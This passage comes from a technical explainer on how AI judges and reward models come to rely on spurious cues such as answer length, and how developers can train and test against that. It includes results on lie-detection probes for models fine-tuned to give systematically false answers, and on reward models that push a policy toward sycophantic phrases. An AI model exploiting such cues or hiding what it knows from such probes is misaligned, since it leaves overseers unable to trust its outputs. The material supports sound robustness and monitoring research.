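| Neither | Groups inferred from a first model's errors | The first model relies on the cue | Difficult or mislabelled items look like exceptions to the cue |
| Unlabelled hard items and a weaker model | Training on the weaker model's labels | The weaker model's errors do not carry over | The cue is much less reliable in the unlabelled items |

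### Pairs that differ only in the cue

If the cue is length, the developer can pad a short answer and give the longer version the same label as the original. A model that judges by length would then give the two answers opposite verdicts, and one would be wrong.

In the two-band example, length agrees with 87.5% of the pooled labels and the model's reading of the steps agrees with 85%, so ordinary training follows length. Suppose the developer picks a random share $s$ of the answers and adds a copy of each one with the opposite length. Length then agrees with the label on a share

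$$\frac{0.875 + 0.125\,s}{1+s}$$

of the enlarged set. This falls below 85% once $s$ exceeds about 3.5%, and the reading then decides every conflict. Length still affects the judge's confidence until every answer has a counterpart. A real network may also need more pairs than this, because the calculation assumes that training finds the best possible fit.

The copies must include both padded short answers and shortened long ones. Padding is easy, but it is harder to shorten a valid long answer without cutting a necessary step, so a developer might only pad. If they add a padded copy of every short answer and shorten none of the long ones, 87.5% of short answers are still correct, compared with 50% of long ones. The padding also becomes a cue, since 87.5% of the padded answers are correct but only 12.5% of the other long answers are.

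Asking a language model to rewrite the answers avoids obvious padding but can change their content. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe this change in content as the central problem with paraphrased pairs. They add that paraphrases do not cover all the ways answers vary in later use.

### Tie training

Many data sets record which of two answers a person preferred instead of a verdict on each answer, and the model learns to score the preferred answer higher. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model learns from such data when only real quality determines the preferences. It analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

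Their theory assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Training then changes the weights by approximately

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top],$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Moya and colleagues prove that the cue generically gets some weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if differences in the cue correlate with differences in quality. More data from the same source does not remove this weight.

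The formula is a least-squares fit in which the target is the same lead for every preferred answer over its rival. When the real difference in quality varies between pairs, the fit gives weight to the cue because this makes the leads more even. Suppose the preferred answer's validity score is 1 point higher in half of the pairs and 3 points higher in the rest. Suppose also that, whatever the difference in validity, the preferred answer is one unit shorter in 80% of pairs and one unit longer in the others. Validity alone predicts every preference, yet shortness gets almost half as much weight as validity.

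A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the cue. The developer adds ties to the training data and picks the "preferred" answer at random. Ties add to the cue's entry in $\Sigma$ but add nothing to $\mu$, so they shrink the cue's weight. Their effect in the example is as follows, with weights in units of $2/\beta$.

| Training pairs | Weight on validity | Weight on shortness |
|---|---|---|
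| No ties | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 25% ties, lengths one unit apart | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 50% ties, lengths one unit apart | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 25% ties, lengths three units apart | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The method's main advantage is that the developer does not have to name the cue, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in it. For the maths judge, a tie could be two valid proofs of the same easy result, one terse and one full of explanation.

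The argument relies on a formula that holds only while the differences between scores stay small. The cue gets no weight in some special cases, such as when every pair has the same difference in validity, or when annotators choose at random with log-odds exactly proportional to that difference. The argument also requires the tied answers to be about equally good. If annotators overlook a flaw and call a valid and an invalid proof a tie, training on that pair shrinks the weight on validity too.

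The benefit also appeared in a small language model, where the theory does not strictly apply. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to choose between hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the street number almost perfectly tracked the hotel's real value. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% when they reversed the correlation. Adding 30% ties with large differences in the irrelevant details left accuracy on similar data unchanged and raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87%. Ties with small differences raised it to 77%.

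Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties are worth adding. If the model already gives both answers the same score, the tie has no effect. Some ties even increase reliance on cues. Suppose shortness and tidiness have a correlation of 0.9, and the model gives shortness a weight of 1 and tidiness a weight of −0.5. The two partly cancel, and their combined effect on the score has a mean square of 0.35. Ties between answers that differ only in tidiness might shrink the tidiness weight to −0.3. If the shortness weight stays at 1, the mean square rises to 0.55.

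Their selection rule that needs less compute picks the ties whose answers the model currently scores most unequally. On average, this is the best rule that uses only the scores, if the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the training pairs. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on cues about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

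A developer who knows the cue can label ties against it instead of at random, but this can overcorrect if training goes too far. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this approach for writing style, and weights the ties so that preferred and rejected answers have the same style on average. It acknowledges that this does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and factual content, and relies on limiting how far training goes. In the example, if the developer added ties favouring the longer answer until the average difference in length was zero, and then trained to completion, shortness would get a weight of −0.37, and the judge would strongly prefer long answers.

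### Reward models that try to ignore cues

Several recent methods build similar ideas into reward models, and some need the developer to name the cue. Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by the cue, such as ranges of length, and penalize the model when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. One version compares all answers across bins, and a conditional version makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers. The two versions correspond to the two tests for counterfactual invariance described earlier, so passing them does not guarantee that the model ignores the cue.

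To test whether the penalty reduces flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They used the resulting reward models to train a language model, then sampled 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 93% of questions. That share fell to 63% with the penalty on all answers and to 20% with the conditional version.

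The conditional version was not always better. On film reviews in which the topic predicted the sentiment, it cut the average size of the bias from 18 to 6 on the researchers' scale, but accuracy on reviews mentioning those topics fell from 74% to 58%. The other version cut the bias only to 12 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version had the least bias and the highest accuracy for most topics. A developer who chose by bias alone would have picked the less accurate model for the film reviews.

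*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the effect of length on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The researchers found that lengthening steps by duplicating or rewording text, without changing the logic, raised the scores. Their method combines a fixed penalty per token with a second network that learns to estimate the part of the score due to length. They train both networks together to make the main score correlate with length as little as possible and the second network's output as much as possible.

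They used the reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The full method raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter on average. The fixed penalty alone made them 11% shorter but did not improve accuracy. A uniform penalty can penalise necessary steps as well as wordy ones, which could be a bigger problem on hard questions that need long steps.

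Length can also lower an answer's score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that ordinary reward models for whole maths solutions gave lower scores to longer ones, as in the running example. A developer therefore has to check whether their own model scores longer answers higher or lower before choosing a correction.

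Their method, CausalRM, works without a named cue. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. A second predictor is trained to recover the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. CausalRM's rewards varied much less with length than those of the other models. When the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in dialogue data, CausalRM's average accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, while an ordinary reward model's fell by 11.4.

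It is less clear why this works, because nothing in the objective specifies which part a cue belongs in. Training removes from the second part anything that predicts the preference. Length predicts it too, so the objective seems to allow length to end up in the part that determines the reward. On maths, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.7% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on the harder problems of MATH.

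Srivastava and colleagues also avoid naming the cue. In their method, Crome, they ask a language model what makes an answer good, then have it rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities. This gives new pairs with a clear preference. To make ties, where neither answer is better, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. For example, two answers about triangles are equally useless for a question about prime numbers, however much they differ in length or style. These ties need no rewriting, so they avoid the problem with paraphrases.

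Crome raised the accuracy of a model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. An earlier data-augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. But Crome beat RRM in only three of six comparisons on the benchmark's hard chat questions. One possible weakness is that a network could learn to check relevance first, label irrelevant answers a tie, and still use length to choose between relevant ones.

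None of these four projects trained only on easy items and tested on hard ones. Their results show that developers can reduce a model's reliance on a cue, but not that the model then applies the rule correctly to harder items.

### Difficulty bands without a known cue

A developer who has labels in several difficulty bands but no suspect cue can use invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every band. Another option is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. With $R_b(f)$ for the average loss in band $b$, it chooses

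$$\min_f \max_b R_b(f),$$

the model whose loss in its worst band is as low as possible.

The table shows both of these applied to the two-band example, where $r$ is the reading and $c$ is the length. Length is again assumed to be uninformative on hard items.

| Method | Prediction | Squared error, worst labelled band | Squared error, hard items | Correct verdicts, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
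| Ordinary training | $0.42r + 0.53c$ | 0.42 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Group DRO | $0.54r + 0.37c$ | 0.40 | 0.67 | 85% |
| Invariant risk minimization | $0.7r$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 85% |

Group DRO does fairly well here. It optimizes predictions for its worst band, where length is less reliable, so it gives the reading more weight than length. But it still uses length to the extent that length improves predictions in that band.

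If length agrees with the label on 90% of answers in the second band instead of 80%, group DRO gives $0.37r + 0.59c$. This judge's verdict always matches the length cue, so it is right on only half of the hard items. The full objective of invariant risk minimization still gives $0.7r$, because the reliability of length still differs between the bands.

The difference comes from what each method assumes about new items. A model's loss on any mixture of the labelled bands cannot exceed its loss on the worst band, so group DRO limits the loss on hard items if they behave like such a mixture. If the cue is less reliable on hard items than in any labelled band, the training data doesn't contain the relevant worst case. Invariant risk minimization instead assumes that whatever varied between the labelled bands may vary further, and that whatever stayed the same will remain so. This caution increases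 error when it is unnecessary. If length still agreed with the label on 80% of hard items, group DRO's error there would be 0.40, compared with 0.51 for invariant risk minimization.

Group DRO does not require any relation to be exactly the same in every band. If the model reads the steps a little less accurately in the second band, group DRO only adjusts its weights. However, if annotators make many random errors in one band, that band may have the highest loss whichever features the model uses, and group DRO will concentrate on it even though the excess loss comes from noise. Noisy labels can also give the cue an advantage over the rule, as Qiao and Low's analysis showed.

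Group DRO is more useful if the developer can measure the cue. They can then sort the answers into four groups: short correct, long correct, short incorrect and long incorrect. In the example, the prediction with the lowest worst-group error is $0.7r$, the same as with invariant risk minimization, because any weight on length raises the error on the exceptions. Group DRO works even when length is equally reliable in every labelled band, provided there are enough exceptions to learn from, since a large network may memorise a handful of them.

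### Groups inferred from a first model's errors

Some methods try to find the exceptions when the developer has neither a named cue nor useful bands. They train a first model in the ordinary way, assume it relies on the cue, and treat the items it gets wrong as exceptions.

Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the items the first got wrong. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, with more weight on items that are easy for the first network when training the first, and on items that are relatively hard for the first when training the second. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) splits the items into groups so that a first model's predictions are as inconsistent as possible between groups, then applies an invariance method to those groups.

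The assumption fits the earlier results on networks that learn a simple cue before the rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for another simplified network, if the cue is strong and common enough. Because the first model learns the cue first, there is also reason to stop training it early, before it learns the exceptions.

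The approach can work well when the assumption holds. In the pooled two-band data, a first judge that follows length is wrong on exactly the exceptions, which are 12.5% of the answers. If the second judge's training counts each exception seven times, length agrees with half of the weighted labels and no longer helps. Any factor from 2 to 39 makes the verdicts follow the reading. With a factor of 40 or more, the exceptions outweigh the other answers so heavily that the judge learns to favour long answers. Developers usually choose such settings with a validation set in which they know the exceptions, which they cannot do without knowing the cue.

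The same procedure can do harm when the first model has learned the rule. Suppose all the answers come from the second band, where length agrees with 80% of the labels and the reading with 85%. The first judge follows its reading, so it gets wrong the answers whose steps it misread. If the second judge counts each of those answers seven times, the reading agrees with only 45% of the weighted labels while length still agrees with 80%, so the second judge learns to follow length. EIIL failed similarly on the earlier colour task where colour was the stable feature.

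A model's errors on real data have several causes. In the earlier set of 1,000 items, the cue agrees with the true label 95% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, so a model that follows the cue disagrees with 140 of the recorded labels. Of those 140 items, 45 are correctly labelled exceptions to the cue and 95 are mislabelled items that fit it. Giving all 140 extra weight would mostly teach the second model the annotators' mistakes.

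Difficulty makes this worse for a developer of the maths judge. Even an easy set includes some answers that are hard for the model to read, and the first model will get many of them wrong whether or not they break the length pattern. Reading some of the flagged answers would help the developer distinguish these errors from ones caused by relying on length. If most of the flagged answers are long valid ones and short invalid ones, the first model has probably relied on length. The developer then knows the cue and can use one of the more direct methods.

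### Hard items labelled by a weaker model

Developers often have many unlabelled hard items. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model learns from the labelled data and then labels other items, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than the weaker one. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study whether this still happens when the data contain a misleading cue.

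Their theory divides items into a majority group and a minority group, which for the maths judge would be the answers that fit the length cue and the exceptions. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the labelled data, $\eta_u$ the share in the unlabelled data and $\eta_t$ the share in the test data. In the simplest case, where the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the parts of their errors caused by the group imbalance are proportional to

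$$\text{weaker model: } (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{stronger model: } (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

The next table gives these terms for test data in which half of the items are exceptions.

| Exceptions in labelled data | Exceptions in unlabelled data | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The first two rows imply that if the weaker model learned from easy answers with few exceptions, the stronger model inherits less of this error by training on more easy answers than by training on hard ones. Liu and colleagues use the example in the last row to show that weak-to-strong training can fail. The stronger model is still less affected by noisy labels, but if the groups are far enough apart, the larger imbalance term outweighs that advantage no matter how many unlabelled items there are.

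Their experiments with image classifiers followed this pattern. When the weaker model had trained on data with few exceptions, the stronger model improved on it most reliably if the unlabelled data had equally few. The improvement shrank as they added exceptions to the unlabelled data, even though balanced data would normally be better.

Hard items may still be useful to a developer, because the theory assumes that the rule features have the same distribution in both groups and so leaves out anything the stronger model might learn from new content. The theory also describes a milder problem than the running example. In the theory, both models can represent the rule perfectly, and the weaker one makes errors only because it has a limited number of noisy labels. A weaker model that had learned to rely on length would pass on a more consistent error.

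Liu and colleagues propose training the stronger model a second time, using only the items on which it is most confident. They also replace the usual loss with

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the stronger model gives to the weaker model's label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. This limits the cost of rejecting a bad label. If $p$ is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, while this one is 1.4 with $q$ at 0.7.

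The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. The method needs no information about the groups, but part of its benefit comes from discarding exceptions. When the weaker model was biased and the unlabelled data balanced, the confident items included fewer exceptions, which brought the unlabelled set closer to the data the weaker model was trained on.

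That is almost the opposite of Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the items that a first model gets wrong. The advice differs because the labels come from different sources. If people labelled an item reliably, a model's disagreement with the label may mean that the item is an exception to the cue, but if a weaker model supplied the label, the label may be wrong. A developer with reliable easy labels and machine-labelled hard items may therefore need to treat the two sets differently.

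### Why published rankings are a weak guide

The developer also has to choose a fine-tuning method, and no method seems to be best for every task. In experiments that compared data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation, models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. Preference-based methods, including DPO, were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a lot of context. Naming the intended feature in the prompt takes little effort, and it usually helped fine-tuned models in the feature contests.

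Methods designed to remove spurious correlations are also hard to rank. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 methods by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. Eight methods came first on at least one of the 11 data sets, and Group DRO did so on three, including MNLI. One method was at or near the top on Waterbirds but second from last on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method differed even between Waterbirds and a copy of it with city backgrounds.

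Some benchmarks may not measure reliance on spurious cues. Bell and colleagues expect a good benchmark to meet three conditions: ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others, different methods get different scores, and similar benchmarks rank the methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds, met none of them. Liu and colleagues' second round of training had its largest average gain on data from the same source as ImageNetBG, although they changed the mix of backgrounds.

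To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives small groups more weight. They then calculate

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The researchers suggest calculating $K$ for one's own data and choosing a method that does well on the benchmark with the closest $K$.

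The developer of the maths judge could do this with the easy answers that break the length pattern, if there are enough of them. This would measure how much length matters for easy answers, but length could matter much more or much less for hard ones.

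## Testing which signal the model follows on hard items

Whichever training method the developer chooses, they still need to test whether the judge follows validity or length on hard answers. They can do this with long valid answers and short invalid ones, because judging by validity and judging by length give opposite verdicts on them. A judge that follows either signal gets the other hard answers right, so those answers can't show which signal it follows.

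### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose that length decides a share $\lambda$ of the judge's verdicts on hard answers, and that its reading of the steps, which is right with probability $q$, decides the rest. If neither the misreadings nor the choice of signal depends on whether length is misleading, then

$$\text{accuracy where length agrees with the label} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q,$$

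$$\text{accuracy where length disagrees with the label} = (1-\lambda)\,q.$$

The difference between the two is $\lambda$, but the average can hide it completely. In the earlier example, for instance, length agrees with the correct label on 70% of hard answers and $q$ is 0.7.

| Share of verdicts that length decides | Accuracy, length agrees | Accuracy, length disagrees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
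| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 82% | 42% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Any other value of $\lambda$ would also give an average of 70%, so the developer has to measure the two groups separately. Telling the extremes apart takes few labels, though estimating a mixture takes many more. For example, a judge that reads the steps with 70% accuracy would get five conflicting answers in a row wrong only about once in 400 tries.

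Accuracy on held-out easy items is an even poorer substitute, because the cue works there. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI. On held-out items of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the nearly identical scores on familiar items were of very little use for predicting how a copy would do when the cue conflicted with the correct answer.

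In artificial tasks, researchers can create items on which the shortcut and the rule conflict. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) uses 2,048 items on which the shortcut always agrees with the rule and another 2,048 on which it never does. It counts a model as having learned the rule only if the model gets every item in the second set right. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) also tests models with the cue suppressed. Image models trained with highly predictive textures often failed both when the texture pointed to the wrong class and when it was missing. Training with a less predictive texture helped, but later fine-tuning on images full of the shortcut could quickly undo the benefit. Developers should therefore repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning.

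Someone has to label real hard answers before the developer can tell which ones are conflicts. The developer could avoid this labelling by taking published, well-checked proofs and planting an error in copies of some of them. Using both short and long proofs gives all four combinations of length and validity with little expert time. The test may be too lenient, though, because planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones and the model may have seen the published proofs in pretraining. Both would make validity easier to judge from the steps, so the model would have less need to rely on length.

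For questions about truth, a similar test uses claims that sound false but are true, or the reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives a model examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tests the model on surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so later versions of a model did not always do better than earlier ones.

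### Probes on models that give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, combined a change in difficulty with a conflict between two signals. They fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 data sets of two-choice questions. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and contained a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high. In natural language inference, his answer depended on whether the hypothesis contained a negation, one of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found.

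The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations, using only the easiest quarter of the questions and only Alice's contexts. In this training data, the model's answer matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either one. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions in Bob's contexts, where the two answers often differ.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's labels, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

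| Probe, tested on hard questions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Floor: trained on Bob's labels | 0.53 |
| Best method trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | 0.79 |
| Ceiling: trained and tested on Alice's contexts | 0.87 |

The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. This is good evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can follow the truth on hard ones even when the model's output is false.

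The results behind the average vary widely between data sets. The same method recovered 86% of the gap on natural language inference and 40% on science questions. On a data set about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so even a probe that followed Bob would have scored well. Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had trouble learning Bob's errors there. They also tested the probes without the change in difficulty, scoring only questions where Alice and Bob disagree, to see more clearly which signal the probes followed. On those questions, the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answers.

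Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Among the probes trained with labels, performance on Alice's easy questions poorly predicted which would transfer well. McCoy and colleagues found the same problem with fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning had given the models correct labels in Alice's contexts, so it may have taught them some of the knowledge that the probes later found. A developer with only easy labels, such as the developer of the maths judge, lacks this advantage because they cannot provide correct labels for hard answers.

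Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels from hard questions. They recorded how probe scores at every layer vary together on Alice's easy questions, then flagged hard questions with unusual patterns. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, the method might miss a maths judge's reliance on length if the judge also relied on length for easy answers, because the reference data would contain the same reliance.

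Later tests of truth probes have given mixed results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on simple facts work on other recall questions but much less well on most questions that require counting facts. A probe trained on one counting task had an AUROC of 0.57 on a harder one, while a probe trained on the harder task reached 0.82. The activations contained the information, but training on the easier task did not teach the probe to use it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) adds that when truth and the prescribed answer match on every training example, taking activations from a different part of the text cannot separate them.

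A probe that finds no useful signal should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A score well below that is more revealing, because it means the probe has found a signal that now points the wrong way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the kinds together scored high on every one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests for such reversals with data sets in which true statements are the less likely ones, or contradict the beliefs of the character the model is playing.

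### Features that distract from the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether conspicuous features can distract a model from the truth. One method trained a probe on labelled comparisons of two numbers and applied it to harder tasks. Others used no correct labels. For the maths task, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K word problem and asked which was right. They added a feature to one solution, chosen at random.

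| Added feature | How it marks one solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentions that a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Within 2 points |

A 10-point fall in accuracy can mean that a method relies a good deal on the feature. The professor is right half the time, so following the professor gives 50% accuracy. If a method scored 80% without the professor and 70% with one, the earlier formulas imply that the professor's opinion determined a third of its verdicts. The method would be right on 87% of questions where the professor was right, but only 53% where the professor was wrong.

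The problem was worse with political statements. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of almost every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions in the model's activations.

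These experiments test distraction by features unrelated to truth. The number comparisons did not train the probe to treat professors as right or one political side as truthful. In the running example, using length helps the judge match the easy labels, so the judge could rely on length more than the probe relied on these features, but the experiments did not measure that. A feature's effect also depends on how it appears. Sycophancy was among the weakest features in the earlier contests, where the model had to recognise it in a passage, but a professor's opinion in the prompt was the strongest distraction here.

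Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct label. They wanted confident scores for the maths and intermediate ones for the value judgements. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but no method that worked without labels from the target task gave confident scores mainly to the maths. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed when nobody has reliable labels for the real task. So a judge's confidence about a hard answer is weak evidence that its verdict has a sound basis.

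### Changing only the cue

Developers can test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing that cue in unlabelled hard answers and seeing whether the model's verdict changes. If padding a proof without altering its argument changes the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect", length affected the verdict, whether or not the proof was valid.

As with paraphrased training pairs, it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this problem when a language model does the rewriting. In one test, they measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, after adding typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original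 with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore shows that the vowel had no effect.

Their method therefore compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. If $R$ is the score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is answer $y$ rewritten to be long ($w=1$) or short ($w=0$), the estimated effect of length for an answer that starts out long is

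$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Other changes cancel on average if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on length. For several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from this simpler comparison. The double rewrite is also cheap, at roughly $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

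Proofs can violate the first condition, because shortening may remove a necessary step and lengthening may not restore it. Suppose a judge follows validity perfectly, and shortening breaks 20% of valid proofs. If a proof starts out long, both versions in the double comparison have been through shortening, so the errors cancel. If it starts out short, the long version is intact and the short one is broken 20% of the time. The judge then seems to favour length, although it is only responding to the missing steps. The developer could avoid this by using only proofs that start out long, or by checking a sample of the edits.

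A cue swap tests only the cue the developer thought of. A judge whose verdicts never change with length could still be following layout or topic.

### Comparing calibration across bands

A judge is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 90% likely to be correct, 90% are correct. Wald, Feder and colleagues propose checking this separately in each environment (*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, 2021). If a diagnosis model rates some patients 90% likely to be ill, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on a spurious feature.

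The two-band example shows what the developer might see. Ordinary training gave length slightly more weight than the reading of the steps.

| Judge | Type of answer | Predicted chance of "correct" | Share correct, easiest band | Share correct, next band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Short, reads as invalid | 55% | 77% | 41% |
| Reading only | Reads as valid | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The test needs labels only for easy answers, as long as they come from more than one band. It also catches the false solution that the practical version of invariant risk minimization accepted when the reading was right 86% of the time. Under that solution, the judge gives a long answer that reads as valid a 78% chance of being correct, but 24% of such answers are correct in one band and 61% in the other.

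Wald and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a linear classifier with normally distributed features does not rely on spurious features at all if it is calibrated in enough environments. The number of environments must be more than twice the number of spurious features, so if each difficulty band is treated as an environment, ten spurious cues would require at least 21 bands.

A judge can pass the test without being useful. For example, if half of the answers in each band are correct, a judge that gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated. The test also fails to detect a cue that is equally reliable in every labelled band, as does invariant risk minimization, and it can reject the rule if label noise or misreading grows with difficulty.

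### Labelling the answers on which models disagree

If several models fit the easy labels equally well but differ on a hard answer, a label for that answer shows which of them to trust. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train such models together as output heads on one shared network. All heads learn the labelled data, and a penalty pushes their predictions on unlabelled target data towards statistical independence. Independence is a better target here than maximum disagreement, because a head that always contradicts a length-following head also depends on length. The developer then gets labels for the items where the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

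This can save a lot of labelling. In tests where the cue matched every training label, the method did better with four labels from the target data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement and disagreement in a similar way to choose among existing models, and needed over 70% less labelling to find the best one than the previous best method. A developer might not need a special training procedure, since McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT behaved so differently after ordinary training on the same data.

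In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) keep all the heads of a reward model and weight each one by $e^{-\text{errors}}$, where errors are counted on a few labelled examples. Suppose length and validity favour different answers on these examples. If a head that follows length got five wrong and a head that follows validity got one wrong, the second would receive 98% of their combined weight.

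None of this helps if no candidate follows the rule. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that success depends heavily on the unlabelled data. Training for independence works best when the cue is right on half of the unlabelled items, while a rival method that trains the second model to contradict the first works best when the cue is always wrong. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. For the maths judge, independence would suit the usual assumption that length is uninformative on hard answers, but contradiction might suit the earlier selection example, where the cue was right on only 12.5% of hard answers. Without labels for hard answers, the developer does not know which case applies. The same study found that choosing the second-best architecture or pretraining method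 lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement.

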